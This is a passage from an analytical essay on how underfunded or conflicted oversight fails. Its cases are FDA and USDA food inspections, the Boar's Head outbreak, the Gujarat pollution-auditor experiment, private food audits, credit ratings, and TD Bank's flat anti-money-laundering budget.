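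Foreign inspections are much further from their target. The FDA reads the 2011 law as requiring 19,200 a year, and the most it has ever done is 1,727, in 2019. At $38,700 each, 19,200 inspections would cost about $743m, or more than 60% of the FDA's entire spending on food in 2023. Officials call the target unachievable. In 2023 they calculated that 4,695 a year would be the best number, given the FDA's other safety measures, but they did not send this analysis to Congress, and they plan around the number of inspections existing staff can do instead. The legal target does little to protect the budget, because Congress never funded it and nobody expects the FDA to meet it.

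### What the inspections achieve

The FDA publishes how many inspections it does and what they find, but GAO reported that it had no formal process for judging whether the inspections make food safer. The FDA agreed to develop one. By June 2026 it still couldn't give a detailed update, according to the follow-up notes on GAO's *Food Safety* (2025).

Without such a measure, the drop in significant violations is hard to interpret. The FDA found them at 614 plants in 2004 and at only 56 in 2023. It also inspected fewer plants, but the share with significant violations fell too, from 1.8% of those inspected in 2017 to 0.6% in 2023. Food plants may have become cleaner, in which case the FDA could reasonably inspect less often. But if inspectors have become worse at finding violations, or more reluctant to classify them as serious, the FDA needs better inspections. HHS OIG asked the FDA to find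 out which explanation is right.

The inspection budget came to about $750,000 per significant violation in 2017 and $2.8m in 2023. Like Stigler's figures for the Federal Trade Commission, these leave out the violations that inspections prevented, so they can make inspections look like worse value than they are.

Between 2017 and 2023, FDA investigators wasted effort trying to inspect 3,237 plants that had gone out of business and more than 8,700 that were seasonal or temporarily shut. In 88% of the seasonal and temporary closures, nobody completed an inspection later in the period. The FDA has since adopted procedures for checking that a plant is open before an investigator sets out, and GAO accepts that this part of the problem is solved.

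The FDA also rarely checked whether plants had fixed violations. For 91% of significant violations, it did not return within six months. More first visits would do little to change this. If money is short, returning to a plant with rats or listeria should probably take priority over a routine visit to a plant with a clean record.

### The cuts of 2025 and the position in 2026

In March 2025 the health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It spared the inspectors, but Perrone (2026) reports in *‘The agency just can’t achieve what is required’* that the FDA eliminated more than half of the staff who booked travel. Inspectors now arrange most of their own flights and hotels. ProPublica found that inspections began to decline after 65% of the staff who coordinated travel and budgets had gone. A politician could truthfully say that no inspector had lost a job, even though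 inspections had fallen.

Perrone counts 1,140 foreign food inspections in fiscal 2025, down 17% in a year and nearly 35% below 2019. *Cyclospora outbreaks expose a U.S. food safety system that’s been crumbling* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an analysis that found 723, down from 805, and 214 in the first half of fiscal 2026. The totals evidently cover different kinds of inspection, but both show a decline.

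An outbreak in 2026 drew attention to the figures. By early September cyclospora, a parasite that causes diarrhoea, had made more than 18,000 people ill since May, and the FDA traced an outbreak to iceberg lettuce from a Taylor Farms site in Mexico. Its inspectors had last visited the site in 2019, and they took about a month to get there after the recall. It doesn't follow that an earlier inspection would have prevented the outbreak. Mexican authorities say they found no contamination at the farm, and the FDA had to withdraw a faulty test result, though it remains confident about the source. Susan Mayne, a former head of the FDA's food programme, points out that the agency also relies on border checks, sampling and inspections of importers. (Food companies hire private auditors as well, who have a conflict of interest of their own.)

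The government also reduced its ability to measure the results. In August 2025 the health department narrowed FoodNet, a surveillance programme that tracks food poisoning, and ended mandatory surveillance of six major germs, including cyclospora. Officials still detected the 2026 outbreak, but finding out whether fewer inspections lead to more illness requires steady figures on illness, and there are now fewer of them. The FDA points out that recalls have declined slightly since 2024, which could mean either that food is safer or that people are finding fewer problems.

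In May 2026 the FDA announced a trial of one-day inspections, meant to let it reach more plants with the same money. Michael Rogers, who spent nearly 35 years in inspection roles there, objects that documenting serious problems can take a week or more. A routine domestic inspection already takes one to four days, so the change may matter little at simple plants. At complicated plants, inspectors could find less on each visit, even as the FDA inspects a larger share of plants overall.

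The larger reform would hand more routine inspections to the states. When CBS News' *FDA making plans to end its routine food safety inspections, sources say* reported the idea in April 2025, the FDA denied that it was suspending inspections. FDA's *The BRIDGE Project* says the agency is now testing closer reliance on state inspectors and plans a national rollout from 2028 to 2030. There is a good case for this, since federal and state inspectors often duplicate each other's work and the FDA already has inspection contracts with 43 states. Handing over more domestic work could also free FDA staff to inspect abroad.

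It is less clear whether the states will get enough money. The contract programme had $13.6m in late 2023, according to the National Agricultural Law Center, less than a tenth of what the FDA spent on domestic food inspections that year. Food Safety Magazine reported that the plan to move inspections to the states had been used to justify a possible cut in the FDA's 2026 budget to as little as $6.5bn, even as states were losing FDA funds. Congress eventually provided about $7.1bn. If the states take on the inspections without the money, the federal government will record a saving while the states become responsible for the inspections that are missed.

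### Taxes for food, company fees for drugs

The FDA's food work depends almost entirely on appropriations. Drug companies, by contrast, pay fees that cover much of the cost of overseeing their products. GAO's *FDA’s Oversight Responsibilities*, published in February 2026, makes it possible to compare the two:

| Programme and source of money | Fiscal 2008 | Fiscal 2023 | 2023 as a multiple of 2008 |
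|---|---|---|---|
| Food and cosmetics: appropriations | $508m | $1,196m | 2.4 |
| Food and cosmetics: fees | None | $0.03m | n/a |
| Human drugs: appropriations | $354m | $761m | 2.1 |
| Human drugs: fees | $327m | $1,479m | 4.5 |

Fees supplied nearly three-quarters of the growth in drug funding, which explains why the drug programme is richer than the food programme. But Congress increased its appropriations for food slightly faster than those for drugs. After inflation, the food programme had about 70% more money in 2023 than in 2008, although the 2011 law also gave it much more to do. The gap between the programmes is therefore not evidence that Congress held back money for food over the whole period.

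The difference is clearer in recent years, when money was tighter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026), the FDA's appropriations rose by about 2% from fiscal 2021 to 2026, while its fee revenue rose by more than 30%. Prices rose by about 15% between 2021 and 2024 alone, so the appropriations lost more than a tenth of their value. Staffing followed a similar pattern. Between 2017 and 2023 the food programme shrank from 3,905 to 3,766 full-time posts, before recovering to 4,024 in 2024, while the drug programme grew from 6,033 to 7,034.

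Fees do not appear to protect inspections, since drug inspectors are more short-staffed than food inspectors. GAO found that the vacancy rate among drug inspectors rose from 9% in late 2021 to 16% in June 2024, compared with about 10% among food inspectors in July 2024. Drug inspectors left mainly because of travel, pay, training and workload, and food inspectors have been similarly hard to retain.

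The fees did protect the review of new products. In return for most fees, the FDA agrees on performance goals with the industry every five years. One goal is to act on 90% of standard applications for drugs with a new active ingredient within ten months after a 60-day filing period. Companies care about this deadline and can easily see when the FDA misses it. Fees can also draw effort away from other work. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* reports that activities that attracted fees grew from 48% to 69% of spending on medical products between 1999 and 2008, and that FDA officials said this had seriously limited oversight in areas without fees.

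A common objection to fees is that they give an industry influence over its regulator. A drug company has less power over the FDA than a client has over its auditor, because Congress authorises the fees and the company can't take its application to a more lenient agency. But the industry helps set the goals, many of which concern speed, so the companies paying the fees help decide what the agency does first. This doesn't show that the FDA approves drugs it should refuse, and patients can benefit from speed too. ASPE's *FDA User Fees* (2023), a brief from the health department's own policy office, credits fees with helping patients get new medical products.

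The drug model would also be hard to copy for food. A drug company can't sell a new drug until the FDA has reviewed it, so it has a reason to pay for a well-staffed reviewer. A lettuce packer gains nothing from a faster inspection because it can sell lettuce without waiting for one.

### Meat plants that cannot run without an inspector

A meat packer is in much the same position as the drug company. An inspector from the USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) must be present throughout slaughter and must visit a processing plant at least once per shift, so the plants have to close if inspectors don't come.

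On March 1, 2013, automatic cuts across the federal government took $52.8m from FSIS's budget of about $1bn. This was about 5% of the annual budget, but 9% of the money left for the year. FSIS planned to send all its employees home without pay for 11 days, probably one day a week from mid-July.

Some members of Congress suspected the government of choosing the most painful cut it could find. *FSIS denies inspector furloughs meant to inflict pain* (Dumas, 2013) reports that Elisabeth Hagan, the USDA's head of food safety, denied this at a House hearing. She said that front-line inspectors and their support staff took 88% of the budget. The arithmetic largely supports her. If the remaining money was divided in the same way, about $70m was left for the rest of the agency, and sparing the inspectors would have meant cutting that by three-quarters. But Hagan conceded that the agency could have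 absorbed the cut more easily with more time to plan, and the sceptics were right that the rule gave FSIS an unusually strong bargaining position.

Tom Vilsack, the agriculture secretary, estimated that a 15-day furlough would cost the industry more than $10bn in lost production and its workers more than $400m in wages. He had a reason to estimate high, and plants could have made up some of the production on other days. But even a hundredth of the loss he estimated would have been more than the money needed to prevent it.

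Meat companies lobbied hard to keep their inspectors paid, and on March 21 Congress shifted $55m to FSIS. In most of the cases so far, by contrast, the inspected organisation gained from a smaller oversight budget. *U.S. avoids meat inspector furloughs, Congress approves funds* (Abbott, 2013) reports that Tyson Foods, Cargill and the American Meat Institute, a trade group, were relieved. A Chicago trader had predicted that the government "will find the money to not disrupt meat production", according to Insurance Journal's *Senate Votes $55M to Avoid Meat Inspector Layoffs* (2013).

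The lawmakers took the money from the USDA's budget for buildings and rent and from child nutrition programmes, according to *Vilsack's Playbook to Avoid Sequester*, a hostile account by FreedomWorks, a group that campaigned for lower spending. The other automatic cuts stayed in force, and the USDA warned that it would have to deny food aid to 600,000 poor pregnant women, new mothers and children, a cut that would not stop meat production.

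The rule is also expensive. FSIS spent about $1bn in 2013 on some 6,300 plants, or roughly $160,000 a plant. The FDA's $156m for domestic food inspections in 2023 came to about $2,100 for each plant on its list. A slaughterhouse needs closer attention than a cereal warehouse, but such differences probably don't justify spending 76 times as much per plant across the whole food supply. Because the law fixes the amount of inspection by the type of food, officials can't move meat inspectors to lettuce farms, even if the inspectors would prevent more illness there.

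The rule also does not fix how many people FSIS employs. In 2025 USDA officials urged inspectors to consider early retirement, according to emails that NPR (2025) reviewed. Rogelberg reports that FSIS has lost more than 1,100 posts since 2024. The USDA says that inspectors still cover every plant every day, which could be true despite the losses if each inspector has more to do.

### Boar's Head: violations that nobody added up

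In 2024 liverwurst from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterium that can grow in a refrigerator. It infected 61 people, 10 of whom died. Between August 2023 and August 2024, inspectors visited the plant throughout and recorded 69 violations. They found the previous day's meat residue on equipment, cracked floors and condensation dripping onto exposed food, according to FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025). Many of the violations were cleaning failures, and the plant relied on cleaning alone to control listeria.

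Each time, the rules required the plant to restore sanitary conditions, and production continued. Nobody treated the violations as signs of a larger failure. A federal assessment in 2022 had also found problems but concluded that "No follow up visit is necessary", as quoted in *Has FSIS been “asleep at the switch” since 2022?*, a blog post by Marler, a lawyer for food-poisoning victims.

FSIS could stop production by suspending inspection, but it did so only in July 2024, after people were already ill and a test had found listeria in the liverwurst. Closing a large plant costs its owner and workers a great deal, which may make officials slow to do it over a dripping ceiling. The threat of a shutdown protects the inspectors' budget well, but it is a clumsy way to deal with a long series of small violations.

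Funding may also have played a part. The inspectors at Jarratt worked for the state of Virginia, which had agreed to inspect on behalf of FSIS. The federal government aims to pay half the cost of such arrangements, but FSIS acknowledges that it has paid less in recent years. Congress has not increased the funding since fiscal 2020, so the states have had to cover the rising costs. The rule kept an inspector in the plant but did not guarantee the money to pay for one. FSIS does not blame the outbreak on funding, although it was reviewing its own conduct. The long list of violations also suggests that a shortage of checks was not the main problem.

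FSIS has since ordered weekly checks for signs of listeria risk at plants that make ready-to-eat food, and in-person follow-up where an in-depth review finds systemic problems. The USDA took over inspections from Virginia when Boar's Head prepared to reopen its Jarratt plant in August 2025, according to *USDA Taking Over Boar's Head Inspections From State Officials* (Henderson, 2025). The FDA, by contrast, plans to rely more on the states. Virginia's inspectors had the same training and duties as federal ones, and they found the violations. But federal funding had not kept up with their costs, and nobody higher up acted on the pattern in their reports. The FDA's plan could run into both problems.

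## Auditors paid by the firms they audit: the Gujarat experiment, food plants and credit ratings

A government that can't afford enough inspectors can order companies to hire their own. Private auditors check company accounts, food plants, timber and carbon offsets this way. The audited company usually pays, which costs taxpayers very little and leaves no budget for a legislature to cut. But each company then decides whom to hire and how much to spend on its own scrutiny. The best evidence on the effects of this arrangement comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran the experiment they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

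### Why a strict auditor loses clients

Suppose a factory needs a yearly report showing that its pollution is within the legal limit, and it can choose among several auditors. If its pollution is too high, it gains nothing from an accurate report, so it prefers a cheap auditor who is likely to pass it. An auditor who reports a violation can expect to lose the factory's business next year, and other factories may hear about it. Lenient auditors pick up that work, and they can charge less because they don't need to take many measurements when they already know what the report will say. In time, the strict auditors become more lenient, cut their prices or leave the business.

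An auditor can favor a client without taking a bribe or telling an outright lie. Auditors have to decide whether a dirty drain is a violation or only deserves a comment, and whether to repeat a borderline measurement. If every doubtful decision goes the client's way, a failing plant can be reported as just inside the limit. Duflo and her co-authors cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman, who argues that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try.

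The main deterrent is the threat of losing one's licence. Suppose an auditor has *n* equally valuable clients, *k* of whom would leave after an honest bad report. A false report keeps all *n* unless the regulator discovers it and revokes the licence. Lying is therefore more profitable whenever the chance of discovery is below *k*/*n*. With 15 clients, that threshold is about 7% if one would leave and 20% if three would. If all of them would leave, lying is more profitable unless discovery is certain, because honesty would also end the business.

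### The old system in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, in addition to the government's own inspections. Auditors had to visit three times a year, sample the plant's air and water, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 plants.

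The court's rules looked strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and could take on at most 15 plants a year. No audit firm could stay at the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. A plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity, which made the audit a condition of operating, at least on paper. (In practice about three in ten of the plants in the study filed nothing in a given year. Some said they were exempt, and others apparently took the risk.)

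But the plant still chose the auditor and negotiated the price. Plants reported paying about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly $800. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. The board barely reviewed the reports because it didn't trust them, and industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board never followed up on them.

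Competition between auditors had pushed the price of an audit below the cost of the work, even though nobody had cut the monitoring budget. A regulator who counted only the reports received would have seen nothing wrong.

### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system for the audit years 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

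| Part of the reform | Old system | Reformed system | Why it might fail alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The plant chose its auditor | The researchers assigned one at random | If the fee didn't cover the work, auditors would still skip measurements |
| Fixed fee | The plant paid about $480 on average | A central pool paid $900 | Plants could still shop for a lenient auditor |
| Random re-checks | Auditors worked with very little supervision | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings | A lenient reputation would still help an auditor get hired |
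| Pay for accuracy, in the second year | Pay did not depend on accuracy | Auditors earned $700 to $1,050 a plant | Without re-checks, nobody could measure accuracy |

The engineers who did the re-checks arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors earned $700 a plant, the next quarter $800 and the most accurate half $1,050, which kept the average at $900. Late in that year the researchers also re-checked a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors there. They could then compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups.

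### Fewer false reports, and less pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate matter, which is mostly soot and dust. The re-checks found that 59% of plants exceeded it. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The re-checks found only 19% of plants in that range.

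Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system put about 85% of readings within the limit, compared with 56% in the re-checks. The reform cut this 29-percentage-point gap by about four-fifths, to roughly 5 points. Some false reporting continued. For particulate matter, auditors in the reformed system still placed 39% of plants just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more violations at the plants where the reform applied. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

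The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had never filed a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (standard error 0.10). J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, gives the reduction as 28% in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of it was in water pollution, and the small drop in air pollution could be due to chance. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it by a third to a half, although the researchers have good reason to think those readings were genuine, since the plants had long records of violations.

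The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because accurate audits mainly led the worst polluters to cut back, and they remained above the limit. These plants responded because they had more reason to fear that the board would act. When its inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% above the limit, it did so in under 10%.

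Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 a plant, including new pollution equipment, and the benefit at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the engineers who checked them.

### Which part did the work

Nobody can tell how much random assignment, the fixed fee and the re-checks each contributed to this, because the researchers introduced all three together. The sample was too small to test them separately, and the table shows why some might have had little effect on their own.

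Bonuses for accuracy started a year later, and reported pollution in the reformed group then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while reports in the old system stayed flat. The timing suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers didn't randomise them, so something else that changed between the two years could explain the rise. Re-checks may also matter by themselves. Auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked became more accurate even at plants in the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check there too.

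Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have worked, because an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money, or pass some of it back to the client, and still file the same reports.

### What Gujarat kept

The pollution board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but the audits were required by court order, and the High Court did not agree to the change until 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the plant nor an official can choose one. The plants pay the auditors again, but at a fixed price.

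J-PAL describes this as the adoption of the tested reforms, but 3ie, which supported the research, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the on-site re-checks had still not started that year. Officials were reading through the audit reports themselves instead. A former official said the board had adopted the practicable suggestions and left the rest for later. Nobody gave a reason for leaving out the re-checks, but 3ie suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have contributed.

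Re-checks require engineers to visit plants every year, whereas random assignment costs almost nothing once the software exists. Even so, the re-checks need not have cost much. If repeating a reading costs about as much as taking it, re-checking a fifth of the readings would add about $180 to a $900 fee, and the board could have charged this to the plants. Without re-checks, the state can't assume it is getting the four-fifths reduction in false reports, because the experiment measured the effect of the whole package.

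Other states were interested but did not copy the scheme. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on their own versions, then kept their existing rules, under which a plant certifies its own compliance once a year. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental auditors. The rules call for random assignment, but another clause allows auditors to accept assignments from a project's owner, and it is unclear how the two fit together. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines. They make an agency responsible for monitoring auditors' performance but do not set a share of audits for it to re-check. Government inspectors keep their existing role, and if an inspector and an auditor disagree, the inspector's report prevails.

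### High marks before two outbreaks

In March 2008 the auditing firm AIB gave a peanut plant in Blakely, Georgia, 910 points out of 1,000, a "superior" rating. A month later a second auditor, NSF, gave it 91 out of 100. Both gave these scores despite noticing mould, maintenance problems and a risk of cross-contamination, according to the trade magazine Food Engineering. The plant belonged to the Peanut Corporation of America, whose products then caused a salmonella outbreak that made 691 people ill and killed nine. The company had selected AIB, paid it and received its reports, according to Food Poisoning Bulletin's account of a congressional investigation.

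Nestlé audited the company's plants itself in 2002 and 2006 and rejected it as a supplier both times, according to CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009). Kellogg let the supplier choose the auditor, relied on AIB's audits from 2007 and 2008, and later had to recall more than seven million cases of food, at a cost of $65m to $70m. Nestlé's auditors saw the plants some years earlier, so the comparison isn't clean, but $65m would have paid for a great many inspections.

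Jensen Farms, a Colorado melon grower, scored 96 out of 100 on a private audit in July 2011, also a "superior" rating. Within weeks people began falling ill with listeria from its cantaloupes, and 30 died, according to Meat+Poultry's *Third party food safety audits under scrutiny*. The farm had recently started rinsing its melons in fresh water without disinfectant. Quality Assurance Magazine's *Jensen Farms Scored High on Private Audit Just Prior to Outbreak* reports that the auditor noted questionable methods but took no points off for them. He graded the farm against basic industry standards, which did not include the FDA's guidance on fresh produce.

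The auditor had also advised the farm. It bought a piece of second-hand equipment partly on his recommendation, and the FDA later named the equipment as a probable factor in the outbreak, according to CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012). An auditor who marks down equipment he recommended is criticising his own advice. India's new rules forbid auditors to assess work they have advised on.

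People looked closely at these audits only because the plants had made customers ill, and many plants with equally high marks never make anyone ill. The two cases can't show how often private audits fail, or that the auditors would have been stricter if somebody else had paid. Government inspectors at Boar's Head had no fee at stake, and production there continued despite the violations they recorded. In Georgia and Colorado, though, the auditors had seen some of the problems and still gave scores that would have reassured any customer.

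### Ratings that issuers could shop for

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors rely on the rating, but the issuer of the debt usually pays for it. Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities, then bundled those securities into collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. The banks needed top ratings to sell most of these products. A bank could show a planned security to several agencies, learn what rating each would probably give, and hire the most generous. The agencies it did not hire generally earned little or nothing. When American house prices fell, the agencies had to downgrade many of the securities they had rated most highly.

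Bad ratings don't prove bias, since many people with no fee at stake also misjudged the housing market. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that come closer to isolating bias. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged CDOs more accurately than its business-side team, and that the difference between the two predicted later downgrades. The agency apparently had people who could have produced better ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) looked at companies rated by both an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The two ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake, which is hard to explain by honest error alone.

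The reforms that followed mostly let clients keep choosing who audited or rated them. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, which gives an agency less reason to promise a high rating to win the fee. But issuers could still decide which agency to approach. Company auditors have had a separate regulator, the PCAOB, since 2002, but companies still hire their own auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which the audited party didn't hire its auditor directly, though Gujarat became an exception in 2015.

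### The case for letting the client pay

Governments would struggle to replace all these auditors. The FDA already can't keep up with its own food inspections. Private audits at least provide an additional check, and the companies that profit from the audited activity pay for them.

Private auditors can also be quicker to hire. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, a 2024 paper comparing ways of auditing AI companies, accepts that conflicts of interest shrink when a public body appoints the auditor, but warns that the extra bureaucracy can cause delays and limit the supply of audits. A lottery that reassigned financial auditors every year could also waste much of their effort, because they may need months to understand a large company's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

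The main argument for letting firms pay their auditors is that auditors want to protect their reputations. An auditor with 500 clients has far more to lose from a scandal than one with 15, so defenders expect a market of a few large firms to be more honest than a crowded one. A companion study by the same researchers partly supports this, finding signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat. But a few large, famous agencies dominated credit ratings, and their ratings were still inaccurate.

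An auditor's reputation also tends to suffer only after the harm. Supermarket News reported that Costco, which had used AIB's audits for bakeries, stopped accepting them after the peanut recalls. Lawsuits against auditors also come late, and they run into the limit Shavell described, since a small auditing firm can't pay for the damage from a national outbreak.

The best evidence that audits can work tolerably well when the audited firm pays comes from factories that supply Western brands. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. It compared audits of the same factory over time and found that auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did. That is about 5.9 violations instead of 6.5, a much smaller distortion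 than in Gujarat.

The most likely reason is that these factories had little choice. The brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid for its audit usually couldn't look for a more lenient auditor. The study may also understate the problem. It would miss any factory that switched to another auditing company, and nobody re-checked the audits, so the true number of violations is unknown regardless of who paid.

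Other differences between audits were about as large. Auditors recorded 4% fewer violations when someone on the team had visited the factory before, and teams of men and women recorded 7% more than all-male teams. Teams whose best-trained member had taken seven more training courses found roughly one more violation. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) recommends rotating auditors and training them better, both of which are cheap. But rotation alone is unlikely to be enough. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years at a plant, and the reports were still false because the plant chose the next auditor.

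Taking away a company's choice of auditor does not require public money, since plants in Gujarat still pay for their audits. Some proposals for AI would also end the auditor's direct financial dependence on the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends doing this before the industry grows much larger.

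## TD Bank: what followed from holding the compliance budget flat

Banks have to check their own customers for money laundering, and they pay for this themselves. Unlike the factories in Gujarat, which had to hire an outside auditor, banks use their own employees for most of this work, on a budget that their managers set. TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States and part of a Canadian group, kept that budget roughly flat for years while its business grew. In October 2024 it became the first national bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money and agreed to pay about $3.1bn.

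TD admitted the facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which is part of the plea agreement. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the money-laundering rules, gives more detail in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), but TD neither admitted nor denied the findings that appear only in the order.

### What American law requires

Under the Bank Secrecy Act, every bank must have written controls against money laundering, an officer in charge of them, staff training, independent testing and a way to find out who its customers are. It must also report every cash transaction above $10,000 to FinCEN, naming both the person who brought in the cash and the account holder. If the bank suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime, it must report that to FinCEN too, generally within 30 days of noticing it.

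A large bank handles too many payments for people to review, so transaction monitoring starts with software that compares payments with a set of rules, which banks call scenarios. A scenario might pick out a business that deposits an unusual amount of cash, or an account that sends money out as soon as it arrives. Each match produces an alert, and an analyst decides whether the activity looks suspicious. The bank may then investigate further, file a report or close the account.

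Much of the cost is analysts' time, so a manager can save money by changing the scenarios to produce fewer alerts. This is often sensible, because a badly set scenario wastes days on innocent customers. The law also allows a bank to concentrate on its greatest risks, provided it identifies them.

### The "flat cost paradigm"

Senior executives at TD expected every department, including the anti-money-laundering group, to keep its budget level from year to year, a policy known internally as the "flat cost paradigm". The statement of facts gives no dollar figure for the group's budget, but it records that TD spent less on its American programme in fiscal 2021 than in 2018, while the American bank's profits rose by about 26%. In 2019 the chief anti-money-laundering officer mentioned the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance in an email to a senior executive, and the budget still stayed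 essentially flat. FinCEN found that TD spent "an order of magnitude less than its peers", or roughly a tenth as much, but did not publish the amounts.

The people in charge of the programme had a personal reason to go along with the flat budget. Both the chief officer and the officer responsible for the American bank listed working within it as an accomplishment in their self-assessments.

In August 2019 a group of these executives met to plan the next year's budget and postponed several monitoring projects, which they described as "opportunities to reduce expenses". One would have made it easier to develop new scenarios, and another dealt with manual monitoring. TD never finished either. It had already shelved a set of scenarios for high-risk customers twice, first for lack of resources and then partly because of cost. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), TD's main American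 regulator, had told the bank to improve its monitoring of those customers in 2015. In three later examinations TD told the OCC that the scenarios were in development.

TD also received repeated warnings. In 2013 the OCC and FinCEN fined it $37.5m for failing to report suspicious activity in a Ponzi scheme. In 2018 the OCC linked nearly all of the programme's outstanding problems to delayed technology projects. The bank's internal auditors found that year that its list of high-risk countries was outdated, and in 2020 they found that many scenario reviews had been outstanding since 2017. Three consulting firms reported weaknesses between 2018 and 2021. Yet TD made no substantive change to its monitoring system from 2014 to 2022. It added no scenarios in that time and removed at least nine.

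### What the software left out

Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD's software did not check about 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion. These made up 92% of the bank's transactions by number and 74% by value. The software skipped most cheques, transfers between TD accounts, and all domestic payments through the automated clearing house, the network American banks use for wages and regular bills.

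The flat budget helped keep this gap open but did not create it. TD had begun limiting what the software checked as early as 2008. If TD's activity had grown as fast as its profits did from 2018 to 2021, a flat budget would have cut coverage by about a fifth, far too little to bring it down to 8%. When employees proposed monitoring domestic clearing-house payments in 2012, 2019 and 2020, managers turned the proposals down or did nothing.

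Because the budget was fixed, TD's managers didn't want more alerts even from the activity the bank did monitor. According to FinCEN, more than 70,000 alerts were waiting for review in 2018. When managers discussed the outdated list of high-risk countries, they approved only changes that wouldn't increase the number of alerts. Staff could remove countries that had become safer but couldn't add ones that had become more dangerous. A later review of ATM withdrawals found that including every high-risk country would increase monthly alerts by more than 250%.

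Some payments went through the software with almost no chance of producing an alert. TD began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, in 2017, and in 2020 it added Zelle payments to two scenarios meant for wire transfers. Those scenarios required at least $9,000 or $10,000 to move within five days, but Zelle customers could send no more than $10,000 in 30 days. TD told the OCC that it was monitoring Zelle, through which its customers moved more than $75bn. Such payments would count as checked in a coverage rate, so a bank can raise its rate without detecting any more suspicious activity.

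### Three networks and five employees

Da Ying Sze, whom branch staff knew as David, ran the largest laundering network. Between January 2018 and February 2021, his group moved about $474m through TD. Sze brought cash to the counter, sometimes more than $1m in a day, and deposited it into other people's accounts. He also gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. He had tried many banks, and told investigators that TD's rules were by far the most permissive.

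A second network, which claimed to trade in gold and jewellery, moved about $123m through shell companies. A third used TD debit cards to withdraw $39m from cash machines in Colombia. Five branch employees took bribes to open accounts and issue cards for laundering money to Colombia.

The plea documents give the total as "over $600 million" in one place and "at least $671 million" in another. The figures are consistent because the first is a looser minimum. But the amounts for the three networks add up to only $636 million. The difference may be money that the five employees helped others to move, but the documents don't explain it.

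Better software would have flagged some of this. In 2011 TD switched off several monitoring scenarios for large cash transactions by businesses, intending to adjust them and switch them back on, but left them off until late 2022. One of them would have produced about 161 alerts on the jewellery network's main account and 271 on accounts that Sze's network controlled.

But branch employees had already noticed Sze. "EVERY DAY CUSTOMER DEPOSIT A LOT OF CASH", one reported in September 2020. The team that received these reports had a backlog and was short of staff, partly because of the flat budget. That August, a manager had allowed the team to tell branches to stop reporting customers they had already reported, unless the activity changed or continued for more than 60 days. Several branch employees concluded that the bank was comfortable with what Sze was doing. Similarly, inspectors at Boar's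 Head recorded violations that went unheeded.

TD was also slow to close the accounts of customers it had decided to drop. For much of the period, a single employee handled thousands of closure requests a year from the branches, and an average closure took nearly four months. Between 2018 and 2021, customers put another $5.16bn through their accounts after TD had decided to drop them.

### Whether skipping the monitoring paid

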